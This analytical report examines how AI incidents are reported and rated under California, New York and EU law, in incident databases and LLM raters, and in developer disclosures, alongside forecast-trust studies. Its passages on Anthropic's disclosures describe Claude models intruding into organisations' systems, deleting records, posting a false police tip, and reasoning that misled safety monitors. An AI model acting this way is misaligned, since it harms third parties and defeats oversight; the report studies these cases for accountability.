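New York's RAISE Act requires companies to report an incident within 72 hours, even if they only reasonably believe that it has occurred. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that legislators secured these terms after the governor proposed California's 15-day deadline and a duty to report only incidents that had definitely happened. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to CIO Dive.

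Developers who must report when they believe an incident has happened will file more reports of incidents that turn out not to have happened, so New York has more need than California to let developers withdraw reports. But New York's legislature later rewrote the act largely to match California's language, and its rule on amended reports is probably the same as California's. New York may also receive no report in some cases, because the text from the New York State Senate lets the state designate equivalent or stricter federal rules for developers to follow instead, even if those rules don't require reporting to New York.

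### No severity scale and no rule for downgrades

Each of the five regimes sets a threshold instead of a graded severity scale. The EU's deadlines differ for some types of harm, but the limit is ten days whether an incident kills one person or 40. A regulator with several reports would have to work out from the descriptions which to read first.

The laws allow for uncertainty about whether an incident occurred and whether AI caused it. New York's "reasonable belief" standard and the EU's "reasonable likelihood" standard let a company report before it is sure of either. But none of the laws requires the company to state how confident it is about the amount of harm. The OASIS format for public warnings doesn't require this either.

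One criticism of the EU's reporting template is that it lacks a field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. Without this field, someone who receives a single report can't tell whether its figures are a first guess or the result of a finished investigation. This confusion would be easy to prevent by giving each case a permanent identifier and recording the date of its latest information, as drug safety databases do.

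No regime has a specific rule for downgrades either. The company rates its own incident at every stage, and nothing like the drug rule stops it from overriding a victim's account with a milder one. California offers a partial check because members of the public can also report critical safety incidents, according to a bill summary reproduced by the law firm Sidley. A victim who disagrees with a company's report could therefore file another, although both might stay on file without anyone deciding between them.

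### Which reports become public

Individual reports generally stay confidential. LawAI, a legal research group, warns that the public may not be able to see company reports to California. However, the state's Office of Emergency Services must report to the legislature every year on the incidents it has reviewed. The California Agency Reports site lists the first of these reports, which will contain anonymised and combined information, as due on 1 January 2027.

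New York's reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Starting in January 2028, a state office will publish anonymised, combined information. In the EU, the Commission confirmed receiving OpenAI's report on the wiki but wouldn't say when it arrived. The Omnibus requires the AI Office to publish certain decisions about companies that break the rules, including any penalties, but doesn't require it to publish incident reports.

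Secrecy can keep attackers from learning about security holes that are still open, and companies will be franker if competitors can't read their reports. But it also prevents outsiders from comparing first estimates with final ones, a check researchers have done for PAGER. The yearly summaries could fill this gap without naming anyone, by counting how many reports companies amended to raise or lower their severity estimates, but the laws don't specifically require that.

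### Ten incidents against eight criteria

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) examined whether reporting criteria catch the incidents they are meant to catch. They designed eight criteria, drawing on AI laws and on rules from fields such as public health and finance. They then applied them by hand to ten AI incidents, asking at each step what evidence would have been available, and varied the details to see when the result changed.

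The first two criteria filter incidents by whether AI was a cause and whether the incident is in scope. The third triggers immediate escalation for some incidents even if nobody has been harmed yet, such as when an AI system helps someone make a chemical or biological weapon. The fourth groups incidents with a common cause so an assessor can rate them together. The fifth identifies the type of harm and rates its severity on a five-level scale, with escalation possible from level 4. The remaining three cover whether the harm crosses borders, whether it is irreversible, and whether a near miss revealed a danger to others.

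| Result | Incidents | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Escalate (needs international coordination) | State-backed hacking; sexualised deepfakes; psychological harm to chatbot users; two Russian disinformation campaigns | Immediate trigger, or severe harm across borders |
| Alert (share information) | An exposed database of an AI agent platform; an agent's public attack on a software developer | Not severe enough to escalate, but a sign of wider risk |
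| Discard | An alleged ricin plot; military targeting; a company's alleged failure to warn police about a dangerous user | AI's role unconfirmed; military exclusion; AI not a cause |

The filters worked as designed when they discarded the three incidents, although people may disagree with the design. The ricin case is the most relevant to provisional ratings because the filters discarded it for lack of evidence. If investigators later established that a chatbot had helped, someone would have to reopen the case, and a sequence of yes-or-no filters doesn't by itself ensure that anyone does.

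The deepfakes and the psychological harm were harder to classify. At the peak, xAI's chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour, but a single image might rate only level 2 or 3. These incidents met the criteria only because the fourth criterion combined many small harms. When the researchers used the scale's numerical descriptions, both incidents scored level 3 in several categories of harm, but neither reached level 4 in any. The scale has no method for adding up scores across categories, so the decision to escalate depended partly on the assessors' judgement.

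Gomez and colleagues identify four weaknesses in existing laws:

- Most triggers require confirmed harm, which a developer often can't see. It may know that thieves have copied its model, but not what they did with it.
- The laws assess incidents one at a time, so many small harms with the same cause may never reach a threshold.
- Some thresholds are hard to apply. The EU's "serious harm" to health has no measurable definition, while California's figure of 50 casualties is clear but excludes many grave incidents.
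- Harm that continues all the time has no single incident to report.

The last of these is hard to fix by lowering a threshold. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Any threshold low enough to detect this would be triggered permanently. The paper instead proposes reporting abnormal changes, such as a rise to 0.1%, which would affect about 200,000 more people a week. This requires a reliable baseline, but each company currently measures different things in its own way.

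The test supports these criticisms less strongly than the paper's title suggests. The researchers applied their own criteria to the ten incidents but didn't report how each law would have classified them, so the results don't show what share of incidents California or EU law would miss. They also chose well-known cases. A fair test of over-alerting would also need many trivial incidents, to see how many the criteria wrongly escalate.

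#### The paper's reading of SB 53

The paper is broadly right about California's law but gets some details wrong. It cites section 1107, which is part of the Labor Code's whistleblower protections, but the reporting duty is in section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code. The paper also says that the theft of model weights counts if it leads to "death, bodily injury, or property damage", but the definition for company reports is narrower and covers only death and bodily injury.

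California's law covers more than the paper's stated threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion, which applies only to catastrophic risks. A single injury is enough if it results from stolen weights or loss of control. The paper's example of a gap still holds, because a data breach that caused 10,000 people psychological harm would probably meet none of the four definitions.

The paper correctly identifies deception as the only Californian trigger that doesn't require harm, but it omits the condition that the deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider this condition the hardest part to satisfy, so the paper's main criticism, that the law depends too much on confirmed harm, is somewhat stronger than the paper makes it. In Europe, the code's five-day rule for cybersecurity breaches may be another exception, since it doesn't depend on anyone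 being hurt.

### The case for high thresholds

High thresholds keep the number of reports manageable. If a state office received a report of every chatbot failure, it could soon be as overloaded as NIST was with software vulnerabilities.

A lower reporting threshold could lead a regulator to find fewer severe incidents. Suppose, for illustration, that a high threshold produces 100 reports a year, 20 of them about severe incidents, and the staff can investigate 500. They investigate every report and find all 20. A lower threshold produces 5,000 reports, 40 of them about severe incidents. If the staff pick 500 at random, they will find about four of the severe incidents, compared with 20 under the high threshold.

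This argument holds only if the staff can't tell which reports matter. If each report came with a severity rating, and three-quarters of the severe incidents were among the 500 highest-rated reports, the staff would find 30. Even an unreliable first rating can therefore make a low threshold workable. But if companies know that a low rating makes an investigation less likely, they have a reason to choose one, so the office would also need to investigate a random sample of the other reports.

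Arnold and Llerena argue that a light requirement, such as a date and a summary, can cover a wide range of incidents, while only the gravest should require detailed information. They also suggest periodic reports for events that don't need a quick response. This would spare companies from writing long reports while they are still containing an incident, but periodic reports would be of little use to a victim who needs to act immediately.

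Another option is to combine a high threshold for mandatory reports with voluntary channels for everything else. Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They found that few systems are designed for both learning and punishment, because people are less willing to report voluntarily to an agency that may fine them. The Federal Aviation Administration, for example, runs at least eight voluntary programmes for pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers.

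Reports from several channels can also improve the information about a single incident. In the aviation agency's database of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7% that had also come from other sources. The regulator can compare a second account with the company's first estimate, which is valuable when the company has no duty to correct that estimate. Wei and Heim compare reporting systems on seven features, including who reports, whether reporting is compulsory and what happens afterwards, but revision is not one of them.

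## AI incidents and how their ratings have held up

Companies' reports to regulators mostly stay confidential, so outsiders have to judge the severity ratings of AI incidents from public databases and from what developers choose to publish. The databases rate incidents on fixed scales, usually from news stories. Developers know far more about their own incidents, but they describe severity in words and decide for themselves when to revise those descriptions.

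### How the AI Incident Database records doubt

According to Paeth and colleagues, the AI Incident Database defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" that implicates an AI system. The word "alleged" lets editors add an entry before anyone has proved the harm or the AI system's part in it. Editors rely on news stories, legal allegations and other public documents. When Paeth and colleagues reviewed the database, it held more than 750 incidents, supported by over 3,000 reports. Editors keep a separate category for harms that haven't happened yet or that nobody has detected.

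The core editing rules don't explicitly address uncertainty. Researchers handle it in the classification schemes they apply to the entries. The scheme that labels causes "known" or "potential" also stores the passage supporting each label and the annotator's reasoning, so a later editor can check the basis for a label before changing it. But researchers had applied this scheme to only 188 incidents, at most a quarter of the database, and it covers why a system failed, not how much harm resulted.

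Severity ratings come from a scheme by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page defines five levels.

| Level | Harm that happened or nearly happened |
|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor inconvenience or expense, easily remedied |
| Minor | Limited damage to property, society, politics or civil liberties |
| Moderate | Injuries but no deaths, or a material effect on money, property, society, politics or civil liberties |
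| Severe | A few people gravely injured or killed, or significant regional or national disruption |
| Critical | Many deaths, or serious national or global disruption |

Of about 100 incidents, annotators rated 46 negligible, 19 minor, 12 moderate and six severe, and answered "unclear/unknown" for 16.

Every level above negligible includes near misses, so a self-driving bus that narrowly avoids a crowd could be rated "critical" without hurting anyone. A separate field records whether the harm happened. Annotators marked it "harm caused" for 41 incidents, "near miss" for 15 and "unclear" for 44. In the unclear cases, readers can't tell whether the severity rating describes actual harm or a near miss.

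Two annotators classify each incident independently, and colleagues then review their work. Readers can report mistakes. Paeth and colleagues found that better definitions and examples reduced disagreement between CSET's annotators but didn't eliminate it, partly because people bring different cultural and personal experience to the task.

Editors also have to decide where one incident ends and the next begins. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The database could treat this as one incident or as one per family, and a single entry for the whole scandal would deserve a much higher rating than an entry for any one family. Developers also make this choice, and Anthropic counted the seven test runs it disclosed between July and September 2026 as four incidents because Claude attacked the same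 company in four of them.

### Severity ratings by language model

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to rate the database's incidents on ten types of harm, including physical injury, financial loss and privacy infringement. The scale runs from 1 ("negligible") to 5 ("catastrophic"), and MIT's preset filter for "severe or catastrophic" harm starts at level 4. MIT adapted the scale from CSET's and added numerical criteria. The levels aren't meant to be equivalent across types, so a 3 for financial loss isn't necessarily as bad as a 3 for physical injury.

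*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that rates incidents in two steps. A language model first reads all the reports about an incident, summarises them and lists the harms. In a second request, the model rates the severity of each harm using only that structured information, because commentary in the original reports had contributed to wrong classifications. The tool also stores a short reason for each decision and a confidence rating, which depends on whether the reports contained enough information. This rating is close to the confidence field that the OASIS format for public warnings lacks.

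In 2025 Mylius's spot-checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. Some ratings differed by more, sometimes because the reports were sparse or inconsistent. On a five-point scale, a two-point error can move an incident from level 2 to level 4 and into the "severe or catastrophic" filter.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) followed with a more careful test, which compared eight language models with a consensus of two human reviewers. The reviewers, who had backgrounds in AI research, each rated ten incidents from the raw reports, using the same instructions as the models. They then discussed their differences and agreed on a rating.

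MIT measured agreement on severity with quadratic weighted kappa. It counts each disagreement as the square of the number of levels between two ratings, so a two-level gap counts four times as much as a one-level gap:

kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Before their discussion, the two reviewers' kappa was only 0.31 for harm severity, which is usually interpreted as "fair" agreement. Their kappa was higher, at 0.56, for which risk level of the EU AI Act applied.

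Two reviewers can agree on nearly every rating and still have a low kappa, because most incidents involve only a few of the ten types of harm. A kappa of 0.31 therefore doesn't mean that the reviewers agreed on 31% of their ratings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two reviewers each rate 100 possible harms. Each gives 90 of them level 1 and the other ten level 3, but only four harms get level 3 from both. They then differ by two levels on 12 ratings, and squaring each difference gives an observed disagreement of 12 × 4 = 48. Chance alone would produce 18 such differences, for an expected disagreement of 18 × 4 = 72. Kappa is 1 − 48/72 = 0.33, although the reviewers agreed on 88% of the ratings. It is low because they disagreed over which harms were more than negligible, the distinction a severity rating is meant to make.

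Several language models matched or exceeded 0.31 on harm severity without any changes to their instructions. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemma 3 27B and Kimi K2.5 scored highest. On the EU risk levels, four of the eight models scored below zero. MIT then had Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' reasoning and suggest clearer instructions, after which Opus 4.6 reached the human level on all five classification schemes tested.

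The comparison favours the models, though, because MIT compared each model with the consensus but the reviewers with each other, and a consensus removes some of each reviewer's mistakes. If the consensus were exactly right and the reviewers' errors were independent, each reviewer would score roughly 0.5 against it. A model could therefore beat 0.31 and still be worse than either reviewer. MIT also tested the clearer instructions on the same ten incidents it had used to write them, which tends to make the results look better. It plans a larger study and will set some incidents aside for checking.

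MIT also ran each model three times on the same incidents to see how often it repeated its own ratings. Opus 4.6 gave the same answer 94% of the time on average across the five schemes, and Haiku 4.5 only 69%. Haiku was among the best on harm severity but the least consistent overall, so some of its success may have been luck.

### Ratings that change without new facts

MIT plans to reclassify every incident with an updated choice of model and revised instructions, so many severity ratings could change even where the facts have not. Even the same model would rate some incidents differently on a second run. A reader who sees an incident rise from level 3 to level 4 would need to know whether new evidence had arrived or a different model had rated the same evidence.

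Neither Mylius nor MIT describes a rule for re-rating an incident when new reports about it arrive. Mylius presents reclassification mainly as a way to apply new schemes to old data and make different datasets comparable. That is useful for studying trends, but someone following a single incident needs its rating updated as new facts emerge.

The June test also can't show how well ratings hold up when new facts emerge, because the reviewers and the language models read the same reports and used no outside information. If the first news stories missed half the victims, the models and the reviewers could agree perfectly on a rating that was too low.

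### Claude and the four intrusions

Anthropic's disclosures between July and September 2026 are the fullest public record of a developer changing its mind about an incident's severity. Anthropic published its first account on 30 July, six days after finding that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. It assigned no severity level but described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It thus attributed them more to the test setup, which had mistakenly given the models internet access, than to the models' behaviour. The models had been told they were in a simulation, and Anthropic thought they had believed it, "arguably reasonably".

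Forty-one days later, on 9 September, Anthropic withdrew that interpretation and called the incidents "serious".

| | 30 July | 9 September |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 3 | 4 |
| Transcripts searched | 141,006 | About 481 million |
| Main explanation | A misconfigured test | A misconfigured test, plus biased reasoning and recklessness in the models |
| Damage at one company | Credentials taken and a database accessed | User data downloaded in bulk and records deleted |
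| The model that stopped by itself | Grounds for cautious optimism | Possibly luck |

The count rose because the first search had missed some transcripts. Anthropic noticed the gap in August while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. It found an intrusion from January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched far more widely, using an automatic scan to pick out 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review, and found no other cases of similar or greater severity.

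The explanation changed because Anthropic used a better method. In July it had relied heavily on the models' own written reasoning, which kept referring to the internet as a simulation. For the September assessment, it also restarted the models from various points in the transcripts and altered the evidence they saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real did little to change Claude Mythos 5's behavior, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The model that had stopped by itself in the original run continued in most of the repeats.

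Anthropic concluded that the models had tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified carrying on. A model's own account of its behaviour would then be too reassuring, much as a saturated magnitude is too low, and reading more of it wouldn't correct the error. A model's reasoning can mislead automated raters too. Anthropic tested monitors that read this reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to conclude that nothing was real.

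Anthropic also singled out different incidents as the worst in the two accounts. In July it said Claude Opus 4.7's attack on one company had the most serious impact. In September it was most concerned about Mythos 5, which had published the malicious software package. The September judgement doesn't correct the July one, because it was about the model's behaviour rather than harm to the victims. The September account also includes a table that colours each model's behaviour from green to red. Anthropic describes the colouring as subjective, and it is the nearest thing to a severity scale in either account.

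The September assessment upgraded the severity only in some respects. Anthropic found no attempts to hide evidence, no coordination between models and no goals beyond the assigned tasks. It considered the behaviour a more severe form of problems it already knew about and unlikely to arise in ordinary use. Its view that the January incident was no worse than the others was still preliminary.

Anthropic corrected itself clearly. It restated its July claim, explained what was wrong with it and admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed. It attributed the thin early analysis to its wish to disclose quickly, but it could have published the facts the same day and left the cause open. The reassessment is a separate post, so links to the July account still lead to the original interpretation.

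Anthropic had given no assessment of a related incident by 9 September. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. In this case, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, says an analysis was under way, and the September post leaves the incident for a later post.

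### A false tip about a murder

On the night of 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It falsely wrote that it might have information and recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting "anything destructive", but not submitting forms in general.

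Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) covers this kind of behaviour and several others, including getting around restrictions on data. Anthropic judged that the cases it had identified so far had "minimal real-world impact" and were significantly less severe than the intrusions it had reported in July and September.

The Philadelphia police took a harsher view, even though the tip had wasted no police work. The website had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. In a statement, the department credited its own safeguards with limiting the impact but said that they "do not diminish the seriousness" of what the AI system had done. It also called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus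 Tip*).

The police and Anthropic were rating different things. The tip would be negligible on CSET's scale if only the actual outcome counted, because nobody acted on it. The police gave more weight to the model posing as a witness in a homicide case and to how long they had gone without knowing. They used "unacceptable" to describe the delay, not the harm. Neither assessment is a revision of the other, and a single severity level would hide the disagreement.

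It is harder to judge whether the tip was a near miss. The police treat tips as leads to check, so a detective might have discarded this one quickly. But ABC News reports that officials didn't explain why the website had classed it as spam. If the filter detected signs of an automated submission, it would probably stop similar tips, but if it caught this one by chance, the next might reach an investigator.

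Anthropic's "minimal" rating also covers a whole group of cases. Anthropic withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request, and gave less detail than it otherwise would have. This protects websites that still have security holes, but outsiders can compare Anthropic's judgement with a victim's only when the victim speaks publicly. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) mentions a second case in which Claude submitted forms to a government website, but Anthropic didn't identify the site.

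Even the comparison with earlier incidents is less informative than it looks, because "significantly less severe" depends on how severe those incidents were, and Anthropic had raised its own assessment of their severity only a month before. A relative rating can become outdated when someone revises the other incident's rating, even if nobody learns anything new about the first incident.

### Novelty in place of severity

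Some disclosures describe how new an incident was instead of how bad. In November 2025, Anthropic said it had thwarted what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out mainly by AI (Smith, 2025). OpenAI called its models' break-in at Hugging Face unprecedented. In September 2026, according to Fortune, OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour in AI models.

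The Hugging Face breach showed that an incident can be unprecedented and still do limited damage. Whether an incident was the first of its kind depends only on whether there was an earlier case, and finding one would not help determine whether the damage was greater than the developer first thought.

### The developer rates its own incident

In all these cases except the UK institute's, the developer found or investigated its own model's behaviour, and chose how to describe it and what to compare it with. Anthropic's July account ended by listing differences between its incidents and OpenAI's, including that OpenAI's models had broken out of an isolated environment while Claude had used an open connection. That was accurate, but a company has an interest in comparisons that make its own incident look milder.

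Anthropic publicly raised its own severity assessment, and OpenAI added four more compromised accounts a week after its first disclosure. Both revisions made the companies look worse, so they don't fit a simple story of companies hiding bad news. But both companies had understated the incidents at first, as one would expect if developers' first judgements lean towards reassurance.

Two cases are too few to establish a bias, and part of the pattern can be explained without one. Further searching can add victims to the count but will rarely remove them, so a first count is best read as a minimum. A judgement about causes can change in either direction, and further work could just as well have shown that the models were less at fault than Anthropic first thought.

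Outside reviewers can reduce the dependence on the developer. Anthropic's agreement with METR covers all four incidents and gives METR access to transcripts from beyond the period in which the incidents happened. Employees may also share confidential information with METR. The agreement's initial term was eight weeks, with an option to extend. Anthropic found the January intrusion while preparing transcripts for the review. However, METR relies on access that Anthropic granted voluntarily. In September 2026, the leaders of several AI companies signed an agreement to police themselves, which President Trump called "morally binding", according to ABC News.

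Affected organisations offer another check because they know things the developer doesn't. Anthropic could tell from its own records that Claude had submitted the tip, but not whether a detective had acted on it. The police found that out only when they searched the website's records after Anthropic notified them. A developer that rates the harm before contacting the people affected is therefore guessing at the part of the harm that they know best.

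### Late detection makes the first rating late

In the earthquake and tsunami cases, forecasters had minutes to produce a first rating because they knew at once that something had happened. AI developers have sometimes taken months to notice an incident.

| Incident in 2026 | Date | Discovery | Notice to those affected | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion by an early version of Opus 4.6 | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
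| Earliest intrusion in the July account | April | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |

(Landymore gives 8 October for the notice to the police. ABC News gives 7 October, which matches the "Wednesday" in Fortune's report.)

The false tip took 83 days to become public, and Anthropic didn't know about it for the first 72. A legal deadline that starts when the developer discovers an incident, as California's does, wouldn't shorten those 72 days. The remaining 11 days mattered too, because the police went nine days without being told that a lead in a murder case was false.

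In the July case, the late first rating gained little accuracy from the delay, though giving consequences more time to appear might be expected to help. Some of the intrusions were about three months old, but Anthropic had been investigating them for only a week, and its first interpretation lasted less than six weeks. The organisations Anthropic reached hadn't noticed anything, so nobody had been collecting evidence in the meantime.

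An early rating of "moderate" can also help a victim more than an accurate "severe" that comes late. A company that learns within an hour that someone has stolen its passwords can change them before much happens. If it learns three months later, it has to find out what an intruder did with them, possibly without complete logs.

Better monitoring would lead to earlier first ratings. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents in tests. Anthropic already knew about these incidents, so the tests can't show how well the monitors would catch a new kind. Public databases can't make up for slow detection, because they depend on published reports. Even the most accurate language model could not have rated the January intrusion from public sources before Anthropic disclosed it in September.

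## Public trust after false alarms, missed warnings and changed estimates

Anthropic and OpenAI both had to admit that their incidents were worse than they had first said. An organisation may fear that people will trust it less after such a correction, and weather forecasters sometimes hold back an update for the same reason. Forecasters also worry that people will ignore warnings after false alarms. Researchers have tested both fears, mostly with forecasts of tornadoes and snow, and have studied whether admitting uncertainty at the start helps.

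### Do false alarms make people ignore later warnings?

About three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms. The most worrying evidence about their effect comes from *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009), which compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false alarm ratios (the share of warnings that no tornado follows). When the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and injuries 14% to 32% higher, after allowing for factors such as the tornado's strength and the length of advance warning.

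Casualty figures don't depend on anyone's memory, but they don't show whether people ignored the warnings. Areas with many false alarms may also differ from others in ways the analysis missed. For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) therefore surveyed 804 residents of counties with recent tornado warnings, asking them within a month of a warning what they had done. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have taken protective action. However, a county's actual ratio didn't predict how common its residents thought false alarms were. The two should have been related if people were losing trust because they kept count of false alarms.

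In four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found that the actual false alarm ratio in a county didn't predict whether residents reported taking action. On average, residents estimated that 39% of warnings were false alarms, while the average in their counties was about 87%. The published figures imply that where the actual ratio was one standard deviation higher, the odds of taking action were at most about 4% lower in one pair of surveys and 8% lower in the other, at the 95% confidence level.

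People who thought false tornado alarms were common were slightly more likely to report taking action, perhaps because people who shelter are more likely to notice when no tornado comes. When asked how a false alarm would affect them, 58% of respondents said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings, and 38% said they would be more likely to second-guess them. These answers are predictions, so they are weaker evidence than reports of what people did.

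An experiment can separate the effect of false alarms from other differences between counties. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had students decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. According to the Society for Risk Analysis' *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015), the experiment had 354 participants, salting cost $1,000, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000. Some students got advice from a computer program. At the normal alert threshold, 29 of its 45 recommendations to salt were false alarms (64%), compared with 38 of 56 (68%) at a lower threshold.

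The students who received more false alarms trusted the forecasts less, followed the advice less often and made worse decisions, though the researchers called the effect moderate. Following the 11 additional recommendations would have cost $11,000 and prevented two penalties worth $10,000, so the extra advice was nearly harmless in itself. Lim and colleagues found that reducing false alarms below the normal level didn't significantly improve compliance. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved compliance and decisions more than reducing false alarms did.

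Together, these studies suggest that false alarms probably do some harm, but much less than in Roulston and Smith's model, where nobody responds if warnings are constant. About 30% of the people Lim and colleagues surveyed lived in counties where every tornado warning in the previous five years had been a false alarm, and this made no detectable difference to their reported behaviour.

False alarms caused by faults may do more damage to trust. A tornado warning usually comes with threatening weather, so people can see the reason for it even if no tornado follows. In Carnation, Washington State, an evacuation siren repeatedly went off by mistake. In Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, the mayor says that he drove to the evacuation site each time and eventually found that "nobody's coming up". This is an anecdote about one town, but a similar fault caused the false earthquake alert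 of December 2025.

Lim and colleagues cite research by Ripberger and colleagues (2015), who found that missed tornadoes, like false alarms, reduced trust in the National Weather Service and people's intention to respond to future warnings. An agency therefore can't preserve trust simply by issuing fewer warnings. The National Weather Service has reduced its false alarm ratio since 2012, but it now gives less advance notice and detects a smaller share of tornadoes.

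It is unclear how these results apply to professionals. The students who salted roads played a professional role but had no colleagues, legal duties or years of experience. An emergency manager who receives hundreds of alerts a year might become more tolerant of false alarms or more tired of them.

### Does changing an estimate cost trust?

In October 2016, US forecasters warned on a Wednesday that destructive winds would hit western Washington that Saturday. By late Friday an extreme storm looked less likely, but the forecasters didn't immediately downgrade the forecast. Saturday was only windy, and critics called the forecast a gross exaggeration. Burgeno and Joslyn (2020), in *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust*, use this case to show the danger of keeping a forecast consistent after the evidence has changed.

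Three experiments, with 363, 162 and 158 students, compared how changing a forecast and being wrong affect trust. Each student advised schools whether to close on Wednesday because of snow, using one forecast from Monday and another from Tuesday. Students lost two points for closing a school and six for keeping it open in six inches of snow or more. Tuesday's forecast either repeated Monday's or changed it, usually by two inches, and turned out to be either exactly right or two inches wrong. After seeing the outcome, the students rated their trust in the forecasts on a six-point scale.

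| Tuesday's forecast | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged and right | 3.45 | 3.54 | 3.70 |
| Changed and right | 3.25 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Unchanged and wrong | 2.96 | 3.10 | 3.11 |
| Changed and wrong | 2.90 | 2.96 | 2.89 |

Errors reduced trust more than changes did in all three experiments. The researchers measured the effects with Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. Errors had effects between 0.69 and 0.79, and changes had effects of 0.24, 0.34 and 0.61. The 0.61 came from the third experiment, where every change moved the forecast across the six-inch line. This suggests that a revision reduces trust more when it reverses the decision people should make.

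A forecaster who gets better information must either change the forecast or leave it wrong. In all three experiments, students rated forecasts that were changed and right higher than forecasts that were unchanged and wrong, although the difference in the third could easily be due to chance. The average difference across all participants was only about 0.2 points. Correcting a forecast may therefore gain little trust, but there is no sign that it loses more trust than leaving the error in place.

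The students also used the changes sensibly. An extra inch in Tuesday's forecast raised their own estimates by about 0.8 inches, while an extra inch in Monday's raised them by 0.13 inches at most. A change also made them more cautious. In the second experiment, when Tuesday's forecast was four inches, they advised closing 23% of the time if the forecast had changed and 9% if it hadn't. Monday's forecasts averaged the same amount in both cases.

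Burgeno and Joslyn (2023), in *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users' Trust*, repeated the task with 398 students and 130 pairs of forecasts adapted from a real snowstorm. This time, larger changes slightly increased trust. Each inch of change reduced the odds of a lower trust rating by about 7%, whereas each inch of error raised them by 15%. The researchers suggest that the changes alerted students to uncertainty. The effect of a change reversed between studies, so it is probably weak or depends on the circumstances. Errors reduced trust in all four experiments.

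Half the students in the 2023 experiment also saw the probability of six inches or more. They trusted the forecasts more overall, and errors reduced their trust slightly less. Each inch of error raised the odds of a lower trust rating by 13% for these students and by 17% for the other students.

Organisations can also disagree, as NIST and software vendors do when they score the same flaw. Su, Burgeno and Joslyn (2021), in *The Effects of Consistency among Simultaneous Forecasts on Weather-Related Decisions*, showed 349 students simultaneous forecasts from two providers. Disagreement between the providers had no significant overall effect on trust, while a forecast error reduced the average trust rating from 3.51 to 2.40. The students took both forecasts into account and were more cautious when the forecasts differed. This is encouraging for a regulator that wants to publish its own severity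 rating beside a developer's.

Changing advice may do more harm than changing a number. The 2020 paper cites a study of African American residents after Hurricane Katrina, which suggested that conflicting evacuation orders contributed to decisions to stay. An organisation that revises a severity rating should therefore also say whether people need to do anything differently.

### Does it help to state uncertainty at the start?

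van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, some participants read that an estimated 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. One group saw only this figure. A second group also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Other participants read about tigers in India or global temperatures, with similar results.

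The table gives the combined effects from the four experiments, measured with Cohen's d. Negative numbers mean less trust than when people saw the figure alone.

| Type of caveat | Trust in the number | Trust in the source |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Verbal statement | −0.55 | −0.21 |

Giving a range reduced trust very little, and its effect on trust in the source was close to zero. Verbal caveats reduced trust more, perhaps because people had to guess how far off the figure could be. Adding only the word "estimated" didn't make people see the number as more uncertain. Readers might also overlook a label such as "provisional", although the experiments didn't test that word.

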